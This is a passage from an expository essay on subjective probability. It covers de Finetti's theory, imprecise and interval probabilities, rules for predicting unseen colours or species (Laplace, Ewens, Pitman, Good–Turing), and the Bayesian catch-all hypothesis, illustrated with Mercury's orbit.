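De Finetti answered that the number comes from the sister herself. His slogan "probability does not exist" means that there is no true probability of the doctor's visit for her price to match or miss. He wrote in 1931 that no experience can prove a person right or wrong about the probability of a particular event. If the doctor doesn't come, that refutes neither the sister, who said 0.5, nor a neighbour who said 0.9.

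Dessalles reads the slogan as placing probability in the observer's ignorance, and de Finetti's own words give this reading some support. In his 1931 essay, de Finetti quotes the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that without ignorance there would be no probabilities, only certainty. De Finetti adds that probability exists for him "only as a function of the degree of ignorance" he is in at the time. Taken alone, this could mean that the degree of ignorance determines the probability, so that two people who know equally little about the doctor should name the same price.

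De Finetti held that two people can know the same things and set different prices. He quickly rejected the view that a person who knows certain circumstances and not others ought to arrive at one definite probability. (He thought this was probably Keynes's position, though he admitted that he had only skimmed the book.) To apply such a rule, we would need to know which circumstances can influence the event, but de Finetti argued that counting a circumstance as an influence just means letting it change one's probability. He gave the example of a superstitious person who has often seen a war follow an eclipse and now expects another war. De Finetti did not share this expectation, but he could find no purely logical or empirical reason to prefer his own state of mind.

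Another passage shows that a probability doesn't measure how ignorant someone is. Suppose one urn contains equal numbers of white and black balls. A second urn contains twice as many balls of one colour as of the other, and we think white and black are equally likely to be the more common colour. We know less about the second urn, but the probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 for both.

De Finetti located the difference in what he called the stability of the opinion. If we draw a white ball from each urn and put it back, the probability of white on the next draw is still 1/2 for the first urn, but rises to 5/9 for the second. Rumours about how someone filled an urn could also change our opinion about the second urn but not the first.

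In de Finetti's account, ignorance makes an event uncertain, and the person then has to supply its probability. This undermines Dessalles's claim that the observer must know the complete set of things to be ignorant about. De Finetti wrote that there are always unknown circumstances that would change his opinion if he learned of them. To rule them out, he would have to know everything, including whether the event happens, and then he would have no doubt left to measure.

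However, in a passage on insurance and other businesses, de Finetti says that "we must consider all the alternatives together with their probabilities and their consequences" before acting. He was discussing how much risk a firm should accept. Deciding what to do usually requires a longer list of alternatives than pricing one ticket, but a firm can cover them all by dividing its possible profits into a few ranges.

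De Finetti regarded counting equally probable cases, like observing frequencies, as a practical aid to judgment that is useful for some events and not for others. Someone pricing a throw of a die will probably count its faces. The sister has no such list of cases for the doctor and has to judge without one.

### Two misreadings

In *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, Berkovitz interprets de Finetti as treating probabilities as instruments for managing uncertainty. Judging them is always partly subjective, but it should be rigorous and use all the available information. Coherence is then only a minimum requirement, and some coherent prices are much more useful than others. A common complaint is that if the number comes from the person, any number will do. Berkovitz argues that this confuses what probabilities are with how people should arrive at them.

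The 1931 essay partly supports Berkovitz. De Finetti says that the values come from instinct, not caprice, and insists that an opinion can be subjective without being arbitrary. But he also says that, by the logic of probability, the numerologist reasons no less legitimately than someone who thinks all the combinations equally probable. He agrees that the numerologist is crazy, but compares him to a person who thinks castor oil the most delicious drink in the world, and asks what it would mean to call such a person mistaken. Berkovitz draws mainly on de Finetti's later books and accepts that de Finetti may have changed his mind on some questions over six decades.

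The second misreading, in Berkovitz's view, is that de Finetti defined probability as a betting price. De Finetti did speak of an "operational definition", but Berkovitz thinks he meant a way of measuring a person's existing opinion, as a voltmeter measures voltage. De Finetti shared Ramsey's worry about the changing value of money, and he also worried that betting against an opponent gives people a reason to hide their real opinions. Neither worry would make sense if the price were the probability by definition.

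In *La prévision*, de Finetti (1937) called it trivial and obvious that bets reveal a person's probability. According to Berkovitz, he later preferred a method with no opponent, in which people state a probability and receive a penalty that depends on how far it was from the outcome.

Berkovitz himself points out that people have no prior opinion about a great many events, and that an offer to bet would prompt them to start reasoning. If betting is a measurement, as this interpretation holds, it is unclear what a bet on such an event measures, unless the opinion forms between the offer and the reply. The sister may have had no view about flat tyres until somebody offered her a ticket on one. She can still price the ticket once she has thought about it, so she does not need a list of events that already includes it.

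### Events that someone can settle

A ticket tests an opinion only if both parties can find out whether it pays. In his 1931 essay, de Finetti required that he always know in which circumstances to call a proposition true and in which false. "The patient recovers" meets this standard only once the sister and her opponent agree on a deadline and on what counts as recovery. The event may already have happened. De Finetti quotes the mathematician Émile Borel, who observed that people can bet on a coin after it has landed, provided nobody has seen which side is up.

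Berkovitz considers the requirement that people can verify the events they bet on fundamental to de Finetti's theory, and thinks most interpreters have overlooked it. If nobody can ever settle a bet, nobody can lose money on it, and the distinction between coherent and incoherent prices disappears. De Finetti admitted that verifiability is often vague and comes in degrees. Berkovitz thinks he deliberately left the standard open so that the theory would apply widely. The requirement is hardest to apply to scientific theories, because a bet on a theory may never end.

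The sister therefore needs a way to tell whether A and B happen, which is much less than a list of everything that could happen instead. This also shows where the page of C's is different. Before the woman turned to that page, someone could have offered her a ticket on "all the paragraphs will begin with the same letter", and she could have priced it without listing any other pages. She could even have priced a ticket on "something about this page will strike me as remarkable". Her own reaction would have settled the bet, although she had no list of the patterns that might cause it.

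However, nobody offered her these tickets. De Finetti's method, like Ramsey's, does not help her choose an event after she has seen the page, and by then she has no uncertainty left to price.

### Whether there has to be one price

The sister's opinion is probably not exactly 0.6, and de Finetti did not think opinions were that precise. He compared them to weights held in the hand. We can feel the difference between 11 and 13 grams but cannot distinguish 12 grams from either. For the original example of the doctor, he suggested that the probability of a visit might lie between 0.80 and 0.95, and the probability of a cure given a visit between 0.25 and 0.40. The probability of both then lies between 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20 and 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. He remarked that if all problems were like this one, it would not be worth writing volumes on the calculus of probabilities.

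De Finetti dealt with vague opinions by calculating as if they were exact, as physicists do with lengths. He replaced his own vague state of mind with that of an imaginary person who is never unsure how confident to be, and checked whether small changes in the numbers would affect the conclusion. He thought that rough opinions can lead to quite precise results in games of chance and most statistical problems. With repeated trials, for example, different initial opinions usually converge as evidence accumulates.

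The statistician Cedric Smith proposed a different solution in 1961. As Vicig and Seidenfeld explain, he let a person have two prices for the same ticket. The lower probability is the highest price they will buy it for, and the upper probability is the lowest price they will sell it for. Between the two, they may decline to bet. The sister might buy a ticket on the patient's recovery for up to 0.53 and sell one for 0.73 or more. De Finetti's theory is the special case in which the two prices are equal.

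De Finetti and Savage replied in 1962 with an example involving 200 tickets. Vicig and Seidenfeld retell it in euros. A hundred of the tickets pay 100 euros each if A happens, and their prices are 1 euro, 2 euros and so on up to 100. The other hundred have the same prices but pay if A does not happen. A person can buy any combination of them.

Someone with a single probability of 0.63 for A buys the 63 cheapest tickets on A for 2,016 euros and the 37 cheapest tickets against it for 703 euros. De Finetti and Savage assumed that someone with a lower probability of 0.53 and an upper probability of 0.73 would buy only 53 tickets on A and 27 against it, for a total of 1,809 euros.

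| | Tickets on A | Tickets against A | Total cost | Gain if A happens | Gain if A does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price of 0.63 | 63 | 37 | 2,719 | 3,581 | 981 |
| Lower 0.53, upper 0.73 | 53 | 27 | 1,809 | 3,491 | 891 |

The person with one price is 90 euros better off whatever happens. They buy ten more tickets on each side for a total of 910 euros, and ten of these 20 tickets are certain to pay, which brings in 1,000 euros.

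De Finetti and Savage assume that Smith's bettor considers each ticket separately and rejects it unless it is better than not betting. Vicig and Seidenfeld object that this rule works for someone with a single probability, but not for someone with two prices who can buy several tickets at once. Such a bettor can see that another available combination brings in more than the 80 tickets in both cases, and so should not stop at 80. Vicig and Seidenfeld conclude that this bettor may buy the same 100 tickets as the person with one price.

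The seller in the example is also incoherent. Anyone can buy the 50 cheapest tickets on each side and make 2,450 euros without any opinion about A.

This reply to the example is convincing. The extra 90 euros comes from the seller's mistake, and people with two prices can take advantage of it if they consider their purchases together. When only one ticket is for sale, a person with two prices may miss a bet that would have been favourable at 0.63, but not a certain gain.

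De Finetti and Savage also objected more generally that a range shows only that someone's knowledge of an opinion is incomplete. If we know only the longest and shortest sides of a triangle, we can calculate lower and upper limits for its area, but the triangle still has a definite area. De Finetti interpreted the intervals in his fundamental theorem in the same way. The sister's prices for A and B allow a price for "A and B" anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5, but for him this meant only that the first two prices do not determine the third.

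The main point in dispute is whether an opinion is like the area of a triangle. Vicig and Seidenfeld discuss a well-known puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg, in which one third of the chips in an urn are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. When a chip is drawn at random, most people would rather win 1,000 euros if it is red than if it is black, but they would also rather win if it is "black or yellow" than if it is "red or yellow".

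No single probability for black fits both preferences. The first implies that the probability of black is below 1/3, and the second implies the same for yellow, but the two probabilities must add up to 2/3. Someone who lets the probability of black range from 0 to 2/3 and compares bets by their worst expected result will prefer red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second. The philosopher Isaac Levi calls such probabilities indeterminate, because the person is not committed to settling on an exact number before choosing.

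De Finetti could answer that these people are incoherent, or that their opinion about black is less stable than their opinion about red. But the stability of an opinion does not affect what someone will pay for a single ticket, and in Ellsberg's puzzle people seem to pay more for a ticket when they know the proportion. They do this even with a complete list of the colours, so a range of prices does not have to come from a missing list.

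With separate buying and selling prices, the sister can also offer at most 0.5 for a ticket on recovery by Sunday and at most 0.3 for a ticket against it, which neither Ramsey nor de Finetti permitted. If she also sold at these prices, an opponent could buy both tickets from her for 0.8 and collect 1. She avoids this loss because she will not sell a ticket on recovery for less than 0.7. The remaining 0.2 is not the probability of a third outcome, since one of the two tickets must pay even if the illness takes a course that nobody has imagined.

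## Drawing from a bag of marbles of unknown colours

Walley (1996), in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, considered a person who has to predict the colour of the next marble from a bag without knowing anything about its contents. Unlike the patient's sister, who could describe every event she priced, this person may be unable to write down Kolmogorov's set Ω, because they do not know which colours are possible.

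Suppose someone has drawn ten marbles, returning each one to the bag before drawing the next. Five were red, three were blue, one was green and one was white. Nobody knows whether the bag contains other colours, or which ones. The person wants to price a ticket that pays 1 if the next marble is red, and another that pays 1 if the next marble is a new colour.

"Red", "blue", "green", "white" and "a new colour" form a partition whatever is in the bag, and anyone who sees the marble can settle the bets. Coherent prices for the five tickets therefore add up to 1, but coherence does not determine how the ten draws should affect them. Statisticians have proposed several rules for setting the prices from the draws.

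### Laplace's rule and the number of colours

The oldest is Laplace's rule of succession. If a colour has come up n_j times in n draws, and k colours are possible, its probability on the next draw is

(n_j + 1)/(n + k).

Laplace derived this by treating every mixture of the k colours as equally probable beforehand, which applies the principle of indifference to the proportions in the bag. The Pólya urn gives the same probabilities. It starts with one ball of each colour, and whenever someone draws a ball, they put it back with another of the same colour. After the ten draws, six of the 10 + k balls in the urn are red.

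The person cannot use the rule without choosing k:

- If the alternatives are "red" and "not red", k is 2 and red has a probability of 6/12, or 0.50.
- If the four colours drawn so far are the only ones, k is 4 and red has a probability of 6/14, or 0.43. A new colour is impossible.
- If there are ten colours, k is 10 and red has a probability of 6/20, or 0.30. The six colours that have not come up share another 0.30.

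With 100 colours, the probability of red would be below 0.06, even though half the marbles drawn were red.

Using k = 2 for each colour in turn does not solve the problem. It gives 0.50 for red, 0.33 for blue, and 0.17 each for green and white. These probabilities add up to more than 1, as with Keynes's unseen book.

### De Finetti's model of learning

De Finetti explained learning from repeated draws by a symmetry in the person's opinions. An opinion is exchangeable if it gives the same probability to any two sequences with the same number of each colour, whatever their order. Five reds, three blues, a green and a white can come in 5,040 orders, and a person with an exchangeable opinion would pay the same for a ticket on each order. Someone who suspects that a trickster is slipping red marbles into the bag does not have an exchangeable opinion, because they expect more reds towards the end.

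De Finetti proved that a person who regards an endless series of draws as exchangeable sets the same prices as someone who thinks the bag has fixed but unknown proportions and spreads probability over the possible proportions. Each draw shifts probability towards the proportions that made that draw more likely. Laplace's rule is the special case in which the person starts with probability spread evenly over the proportions. De Finetti could therefore explain learning from experience without supposing that the bag has an objective probability of red.

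However, a person cannot spread probability over the proportions of red, blue, green and white before thinking of green. Zabell points out in *Predicting the Unpredictable* that de Finetti's model of learning fixes the possible kinds in advance, as do the models of Laplace and two later theorists of induction, William Ernest Johnson and Rudolf Carnap. Dessalles's charge has some force here, because de Finetti's standard explanation of how prices should respond to evidence needs a list of colours, even though his theory of coherent prices does not.

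### Recording only the repeats

Richard Price raised this difficulty in 1764, in an appendix to the essay that introduced Bayes's theorem. He imagined throwing a solid with an unknown number of sides. He argued that the first throw shows only that the solid has the side that came up, and that Bayes's method can be applied only after that throw.

Zabell finds a solution in work the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman published in the 1970s. Suppose the marbles came out red, blue, red, red, green, blue, red, white, blue, red. Someone who ignores the names of the colours can still record that draws 1, 3, 4, 7 and 10 matched each other, draws 2, 6 and 9 matched each other, and draws 5 and 8 matched nothing. This record is a partition of the draws rather than the colours. Before opening the bag, a person can list every pattern the draws could form. Three draws can form only five: all three match, none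 match, or two match and the odd one comes first, second or last.

An opinion about these patterns is exchangeable if patterns with the same group sizes have the same probability. Ten draws can form groups of five, three, one and one in 2,520 ways, and a person with an exchangeable opinion would pay the same for a ticket on each.

Kingman proved a counterpart of de Finetti's theorem. A person with such an opinion sets the same prices as someone who is uncertain what share of the bag has the most common colour, what share has the second most common, and so on. Some of the bag may also consist of marbles that each have a unique colour. A person can have opinions about these shares without knowing which colour is the most common. The theorem also implies that if the draws went on forever, every colour that appeared would appear either once or infinitely often.

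The group sizes can contain evidence that Laplace's rule ignores. In Zabell's example, a die favours one face, but we do not know which, and we consider the other five equally likely. Suppose face 1 comes up 20 times in 100 throws. If every other face comes up 16 times, face 1 is probably the favoured one, and its probability is about 0.20. But if face 2 comes up 40 times, face 2 is probably the favoured one. The other five faces then share the remaining 60 throws, so the probability of face 1 is about 0.12. Laplace's rule gives face 1 the same probability in both cases, because it uses only that face's count and the total number of throws. Alan Turing was apparently the first to notice that this kind of evidence matters, during his codebreaking work in the Second World War.

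### Prices for a new colour

The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed a rule for unknown kinds in 1838. He wanted to "allow ourselves to imagine there may be sorts not yet come out", so he added one more category to Laplace's list. If t kinds are known after n draws, the probability that the next draw is of a kind seen n_j times is (n_j + 1)/(n + t + 1), and the probability that it is something new is 1/(n + t + 1).

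De Morgan counted a kind as known once it had appeared in the sample. With four colours known after ten draws, red has a probability of 6/15, or 0.40, and a new colour has a probability of 1/15, or 0.07. Under this version of the rule, the probability of a sample depends on the order of the draws. Drawing two matching marbles and then a different one has a probability of 1/6. If the different marble comes first or second instead, the probability is 2/15.

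Zabell prefers to hold t fixed at the number of kinds known before the first draw, which is zero for this bag. An urn that starts with a single black ball again gives the right probabilities. Whoever draws the black ball puts it back with a ball of a new colour, and whoever draws a coloured ball puts it back with another of the same colour. After ten draws the urn contains ten coloured balls and the black one, so red has a probability of 5/11, or 0.45, and a new colour has a probability of 1/11, or 0.09. The three patterns with one odd marble now have a probability of 1/6 each.

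The geneticist Warren Ewens arrived at a more general rule in 1972 while studying genetic variation in populations. In terms of the urn, the black ball has a weight θ, which can be any positive number, and each coloured ball has a weight of 1. The probabilities are

n_j/(n + θ) for a known colour and θ/(n + θ) for a new one.

De Morgan's rule, as Zabell reads it, is the case θ = 1. With θ = 2, the probability of red is 5/12, or 0.42, and the probability of a new colour is 2/12, or 0.17. One way to choose θ is to compare the number of colours drawn with the number the person would have expected in ten draws, which is about 2.9 if θ is 1 and about 4.0 if θ is 2. Four colours came up, which fits θ = 2 better.

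Kingman derived the same rule from Johnson's version of Laplace's, which replaces the 1 in Laplace's formula with a constant a to give (n_j + a)/(n + ka). If the k colours share a fixed total weight of 1, a is 1/k. With ten colours, the probability of red is then 0.464, and the colours not yet drawn have a combined probability of 0.055. With a thousand colours these figures are 0.455 and 0.091, and adding more colours hardly changes them. Laplace's rule gives each colour a weight of 1, so red becomes less probable as k grows. With the total weight fixed, the person can let k go to infinity and so doesn't need to know it.

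In Ewens's rule, the probability of a new colour depends on how many draws there have been, but not on how many of them produced something new. A later rule by the probabilist Jim Pitman adds a second number, α, which is at least 0 and less than 1. When someone draws the black ball, the new colour enters the urn with a weight of only 1 − α, and the black ball gains the remaining α. If m colours have appeared so far, the probabilities are

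(n_j − α)/(n + θ) for a known colour and (θ + mα)/(n + θ) for a new one.

With α = 0.5 and θ = 1, the probability of red is 4.5/11, or 0.41, and that of a new colour is 3/11, or 0.27. The choice of α matters more in the long run, because the number of colours grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of draws, n, when α is 0, but as n to the power α when α is positive. Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet, in *Bayesian nonparametric inference for "species-sampling" problems*, prove that a large enough sample reveals α if the model is correct, but that no amount of data reveals θ. Anyone using this rule therefore has to choose θ by judgment. That choice matters a good deal after ten draws but very little after ten thousand, when θ is small compared with n.

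Turing and his statistical assistant I. J. Good took a different approach, which Good published in 1953. The eleventh marble has a new colour exactly when it is the only one of its colour among the eleven. If the order of the draws does not matter, each of the eleven marbles is equally likely to have been the last. The probability of a new colour is therefore the number of colours we expect to see exactly once in eleven draws, divided by 11. We have only ten draws, in which two colours appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is 2/10, or 0.20. This estimate does not require a list of colours or a value for θ.

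The Good–Turing formula works badly here for colours that have already appeared. It estimates the combined probability of all colours seen r times as (r + 1) times the number of colours seen r + 1 times, divided by n. No colour came up six times, so the estimate for red, which came up five times, is 0. The formula also gives a probability of 0.5 to colours seen four times, although there aren't any. Good recommended smoothing the counts first. Balocchi and colleagues explain that Pitman's rule does this automatically in large samples. With θ = 0 and α = 0.5, Pitman's rule gives a new colour a probability of 0.20, the same as Good–Turing, and gives red a sensible 0.45.

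### Walley's interval

Walley preferred a range of probabilities to a single number. He required that the answer not depend on how anyone lists the colours, a requirement that Laplace's rule does not meet. His method amounts to adding s imaginary draws, which can have any colours, to the n real ones. If n_j of the real draws are red, the person's lower probability for red is n_j/(n + s), which assumes that none of the imaginary draws is red, and the upper probability is (n_j + s)/(n + s), which assumes that all of them are.

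With s = 1, the interval for red runs from 0.45 to 0.55, and with s = 2 it runs from 0.42 to 0.58. Before the first draw it runs from 0 to 1, so someone who knows nothing about the bag need not bet at all. The interval for drawing either red or blue runs from 8/(10 + s) to (8 + s)/(10 + s), whether the list has separate entries for the two colours or a single entry for "red or blue".

The person still has to choose s. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, explains that if s is close to 0, a single red marble makes the person almost certain that the next will be red. If s is enormous, the interval still runs from nearly 0 to nearly 1, and the person learns almost nothing. Bernard suggests a value of 1 or 2. One argument for s = 1 is that it reproduces the limits that frequentist statisticians, who do not use prior opinions, had already derived for the next observation. But these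 values exclude some answers that a reasonable person might give. Laplace's 0.30 for ten colours lies below both intervals for red. To include Laplace's answer for every possible number of colours, s would have to be unlimited, which would prevent the person from learning anything.

The ticket on a new colour raises a more serious problem. A colour not yet drawn has, by definition, appeared in none of the ten draws, so the interval for drawing one next runs from 0 to s/(10 + s), or from 0 to 0.17 when s is 2. The interval would be the same if all ten marbles had been different colours, so even after ten new colours in ten draws, the person would sell a ticket on an eleventh for 0.17 and would pay nothing to buy one. This follows directly from Walley's requirement. If merging the four known colours into "already drawn" must not change the answer, the number of colours in that group cannot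 affect it.

Coolen and Augustin (2005), in *Learning from multinomial data*, reject the requirement. They picture the draws as spins of a wheel on which each colour occupies one unbroken segment of unknown size. The ten results mark ten lines on the wheel, and the next spin is equally likely to land in any of the ten gaps between neighbouring lines. The five red lines lie side by side, so the four gaps between them must be red, and the gap at each end may be. The probability of red therefore lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The four gaps between lines of different colours could all contain new colours, so the probability of a new colour lies between 0 and 0.4.

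On this model, merging colours changes the answer. The interval for "red or blue" is 0.6 to 1 if the record keeps the two apart, but 0.7 to 0.9 if it has a single entry for both. Coolen and Augustin see no reason why the answers should agree, because someone who has only the merged record cannot recover the detail. Their view seems right for the ticket on a new colour, where the detail is the best evidence available. However, their model assumes that each colour has only one segment. Without that assumption, every interval would run from 0 to 1.

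The table compares the rules on the actual draws and on ten draws that all produced different colours.

| Rule | Red | A new colour | A new colour after ten different ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Morgan, counting colours as they appear | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Ewens, θ = 1 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Ewens, θ = 2 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Pitman, α = 0.5 and θ = 1 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Good–Turing, without smoothing | 0 | 0.20 | 1 |
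| Imaginary draws, s = 2 | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0 to 0.17 | 0 to 0.17 |
| Wheel | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0 to 0.40 | 0 to 1 |

Apart from the unsmoothed Good–Turing estimate, the rules roughly agree about red, which has come up often. They disagree much more about a new colour. De Morgan's own version makes an eleventh colour less likely after ten different ones than a fifth colour after four. Ewens's rule looks almost as bad in the last column, but only because θ is fixed. Someone unsure of θ would raise their estimate of it after such a run.

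### Working back from bets to a rule

De Finetti would ask whose opinions these rules describe. Schipper (2022, revised 2025) answers in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* by deriving the rules from choices between bets, much as Ramsey derived degrees of belief. The bets are on patterns of repeats, for example that the third marble will match the first, so a person can understand them without being able to name any colour.

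Schipper assumes that the person maximises expected utility and that their choices have four properties:

- Before the first draw, they value bets on any two patterns with the same group sizes equally.
- They do not treat any pattern as impossible.
- The value of a bet that a particular known colour will come next depends only on how often it has come up and on the number of draws.
- The value of a bet on a new colour depends only on how many colours have come up and on the number of draws.

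Schipper proves that a person's choices have these properties exactly when their probabilities follow Pitman's rule for some α and θ. If the value of a bet on a new colour depends only on the number of draws, α is 0 and the rule is Ewens's.

We can also work out the two numbers from the person's prices. Suppose the second and third marbles were the same colour, the first was a different colour, and the person values money in proportion to its amount. If they would pay 0.50 for a ticket on a new colour and 0.125 for a ticket on the colour of the first marble, α must be 0.5 and θ must be 1. For Ewens's rule, one price is enough. If someone has seen one marble and would pay z for a ticket on the second being a different colour, their θ is z/(1 − z), so a price of 0.50 gives De Morgan's value of 1.

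This theorem supports the betting accounts more than any of the rules does alone, because it shows that a person can have exact, coherent prices for bets on a new colour appearing and can revise them as new colours appear. With these prices, the ratio between the probabilities of red and blue also stays the same when a new colour appears, a property economists call reverse Bayesianism.

However, the theorem does not show that everyone ought to have such prices. The third property conflicts with the reasonable opinion about the biased die, in which the probability of face 1 depended on how often the other faces had come up. A person with that opinion would violate the property without being exposed to a Dutch book. Schipper presents the properties as testable in experiments, and as guidelines for anyone who already finds the rule attractive.

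### Predicting more than one draw ahead

Biologists usually want to know how many new species a whole expedition will find. The naturalist Alexander Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, put this question to the statistician R. A. Fisher in the early 1940s. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, distinguishes it from two others: how probable it is that the next specimen will be a new species, and how many species exist in total. Laplace's k is an answer to the last question, which amounts to asking how many species an endless expedition would find.

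Good and his colleague George Toulmin published an estimate for Corbet's question in 1956. Let r be the number of future draws divided by the number of past ones. The expected number of new colours is

r × (colours seen once) − r² × (colours seen twice) + r³ × (colours seen three times) − …

For the bag of marbles, the Good–Toulmin formula predicts 1.2 new colours in the next five draws, 4 in the next ten, and an impossible 44 in the next 20. For the next ten draws, Ewens's rule with θ = 1 predicts 0.7 new colours, and Pitman's rule with α = 0.5 and θ = 1 predicts 2.3.

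Eriksson proves that when the future sample is no larger than the past one, the formula's average squared error in the worst case is at most twice the smallest that any method can achieve. He also shows how to calculate a margin of error, which had been an open problem. For the next ten marbles, his method gives a standard error of about 2.8 on the estimate of 4, but the method is reliable only for much larger samples.

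Longer forecasts need different methods, and the longest need an assumption about how common the rare colours are, so the data can replace a list of colours only for a limited number of draws ahead. One such assumption is that the colours' shares follow a power law. Eriksson recommends estimating its exponent by dividing the number of colours seen exactly once by the number of different colours seen. For the marbles this is 2/4, the same value of α that made Pitman's rule agree with Good–Turing. The forecast for the next 20 draws is then 2.9 new colours.

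### Telling a new colour from an old one

All these methods assume that the draws are alike in some way. Schipper concedes that every inventor will consider their own invention a special case, but thinks a funding agency may reasonably treat research projects as similar draws. Sometimes the choice of unit makes the assumption more plausible. Butterflies of one species tend to cluster, so Eriksson treats each day's catch as a single draw and lets the butterflies within it depend on one another.

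Anyone who uses Pitman's or Ewens's rule must also expect infinitely many new colours if the draws go on for ever. A real bag has finitely many marbles, so the rules can only approximate it. They require the person to expect new colours from the start, so they exclude someone who has never considered that the bag might hold colours other than red and blue.

A price for "a new colour" does not determine the price of any particular new colour. If the price of a new colour is 0.09 and turquoise has not come up, de Finetti's fundamental theorem allows any price from 0 to 0.09 for turquoise. To choose one, a person has to divide the 0.09 among all the colours that have not come up, which requires a list of them or at least a way of grouping them.

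Witt objected in 2009 that Zabell's approach covers only a minimal kind of novelty, in which we know the meaning of every possible result beforehand. Schipper replies that nobody has to anticipate particular results, and that the theory concerns when novelties occur, not what they are or what they mean. This is a good reply, but a person must be able to recognise novelties to record when they occur.

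Coolen and Augustin explicitly assume that on each draw the observer knows with certainty whether the marble belongs to a new category and, if not, which old one it belongs to. This requires much less than a list of colours, but it can affect the answer a great deal. Suppose a second observer looks at the three blue marbles and calls them navy, sky blue and turquoise. The number of colours seen exactly once rises from two to five, so the Good–Turing estimate for a new colour rises from 0.20 to 0.50. The estimate from Pitman's rule with α = 0.5 and θ = 1 rises from 0.27 to 0.36. Norton's point that colours have no finest division applies here too, so the two observers have to agree on what counts as the same colour before they can bet with each other on a new one.

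## Betting on a theory nobody has thought of yet

A physicist comparing theories cannot check which one is true in the way that someone drawing marbles from a bag can look at each one and see whether its colour is new. Suppose that in 1914 she wants to explain why the point of Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun moves about 43 seconds of arc per century further than the pull of the known planets accounts for. Astronomers had suggested that unseen matter near the Sun was pulling on Mercury, or that gravity weakens with distance slightly faster than Newton thought. Physicists now accept an explanation she has not thought of, Einstein's general theory of relativity, which he completed in November 1915.

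She may still suspect that both explanations on her list are wrong. In *New theory about old evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) quote a 1906 passage in which the physicist Pierre Duhem considered this kind of suspicion. Two contradictory theorems of geometry leave no room for a third option, but Duhem doubted that two hypotheses in physics ever rule out all others in this way. Scientists had argued over whether light consists of particles or waves, and he asked whether it might be something else.

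### The catch-all

The catch-all is the hypothesis that none of the alternatives named so far is true. If the physicist treats her two explanations as mutually exclusive, adding the catch-all completes the partition, just as adding "a new colour" did for the marbles.

The philosopher Abner Shimony introduced the term "catch-all" in 1970. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) explains that he wanted scientists to compare only the hypotheses that someone has seriously proposed, and to extend the list as new proposals arrive. The catch-all represented their open-mindedness in the meantime, but Shimony advised against giving it a numerical probability. In 1992 the philosopher John Earman described each new theory as "shaved off" the catch-all, taking its probability from there while the older theories keep theirs. He worried that successive theories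 would get smaller and smaller shares, until a new one had hardly any probability, and he did not think this picture described scientific revolutions well.

Many philosophers have concluded that the catch-all is defective because nobody has a principled way to choose its probability. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, collects several versions of this complaint, including one by Wesley Salmon, who wrote of the catch-all's "utter intractability". The complaint would probably not have troubled de Finetti, who did not think the sister's price of 0.6 for the patient's recovery followed from a principle either. The physicist can also use her experience, and give the catch-all a high price if she has seen many well-supported theories fail. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin proposed a model in which the catch-all's probability depends on how often a person has overlooked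 things.

### What Mercury's orbit does to the odds

The probability of the evidence given the catch-all is harder to find. Suppose that, leaving Mercury's orbit aside, the physicist's priors are 0.6 for unseen matter, 0.3 for an altered law of gravity and 0.1 for the catch-all. She thinks the observed extra movement would have a probability of 0.01 if unseen matter were the explanation, and 0.05 if the law of gravity were different.

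Bayes' theorem tells her to multiply each prior by the matching probability of the evidence, and then to divide each product by the sum of all the products. The first two products are 0.006 and 0.015. For the third she needs x, the probability of the evidence if neither explanation is true. The new probability of unseen matter, its posterior, is

0.006/(0.006 + 0.015 + 0.1x).

The value of x is an average over all the theories she has not thought of. It would be 0 if they all ruled out the observed movement and 1 if they all predicted it with certainty.

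| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the evidence | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen matter | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.05 to 0.29 |
| Altered law of gravity | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| Catch-all | 0.1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.83 |

The catch-all had a prior probability of only a tenth, but the posterior for unseen matter can still vary by a factor of nearly six, depending on x. The odds between the two named explanations do not depend on x. They have moved from 2 to 1 in favour of unseen matter to 5 to 2 against it.

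These intervals are an example of de Finetti's fundamental theorem, because the prices the physicist has set so far do not determine the others. She could replace the intervals with single values by pricing a ticket on "neither explanation is true, and the extra movement is what astronomers observed". A price of 0.004 makes x equal to 0.04 and gives unseen matter a posterior of 0.24. But any price from 0 to 0.1 would be coherent, and she has little basis for choosing one. She could also keep the interval for unseen matter and treat 0.05 and 0.29 as her lower and upper probabilities.

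If she leaves out the catch-all, she gets exact posteriors of 0.29 and 0.71. But this amounts to giving every other theory a probability of 0, and no later evidence can raise that probability under Bayes' theorem.

A complete list is therefore enough to set coherent prices. Learning from evidence by Bayes' theorem also requires the probability of the evidence under each item on the list, so Dessalles's objection is stronger here than it was for the doctor's visit.

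### Making room for general relativity

Wenmackers and Romeijn call their solution open-minded Bayesianism. In its "vocal" form, a person writes symbols for the catch-all's prior and for x, and keeps them in every calculation. In its "silent" form, every probability is conditional on the true theory being among those named. They recommend a hybrid, in which the person uses the silent form until someone proposes a new theory, and then works out how much of the catch-all's prior to give it.

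The silent probabilities are like Ramsey's degrees of belief in one event given another. They are prices for bets that both parties call off if the catch-all is true. After the physicist takes Mercury's orbit into account, the silent probabilities are 0.29 for unseen matter and 0.71 for an altered law.

Suppose she then reads Einstein's paper. Looking back, she decides that general relativity should have had 0.02 of the catch-all's 0.1, which leaves 0.08 for theories that are still unknown. General relativity predicts an extra movement of about 43 seconds of arc, so she gives the evidence a probability of 0.9 if the theory is true, allowing for measurement error. The three products are 0.006, 0.015 and 0.018, and dividing each by their sum gives silent prices of 0.15 for unseen matter, 0.38 for an altered law and 0.46 for general relativity. The odds between unseen matter and an altered law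 are still 2 to 5.

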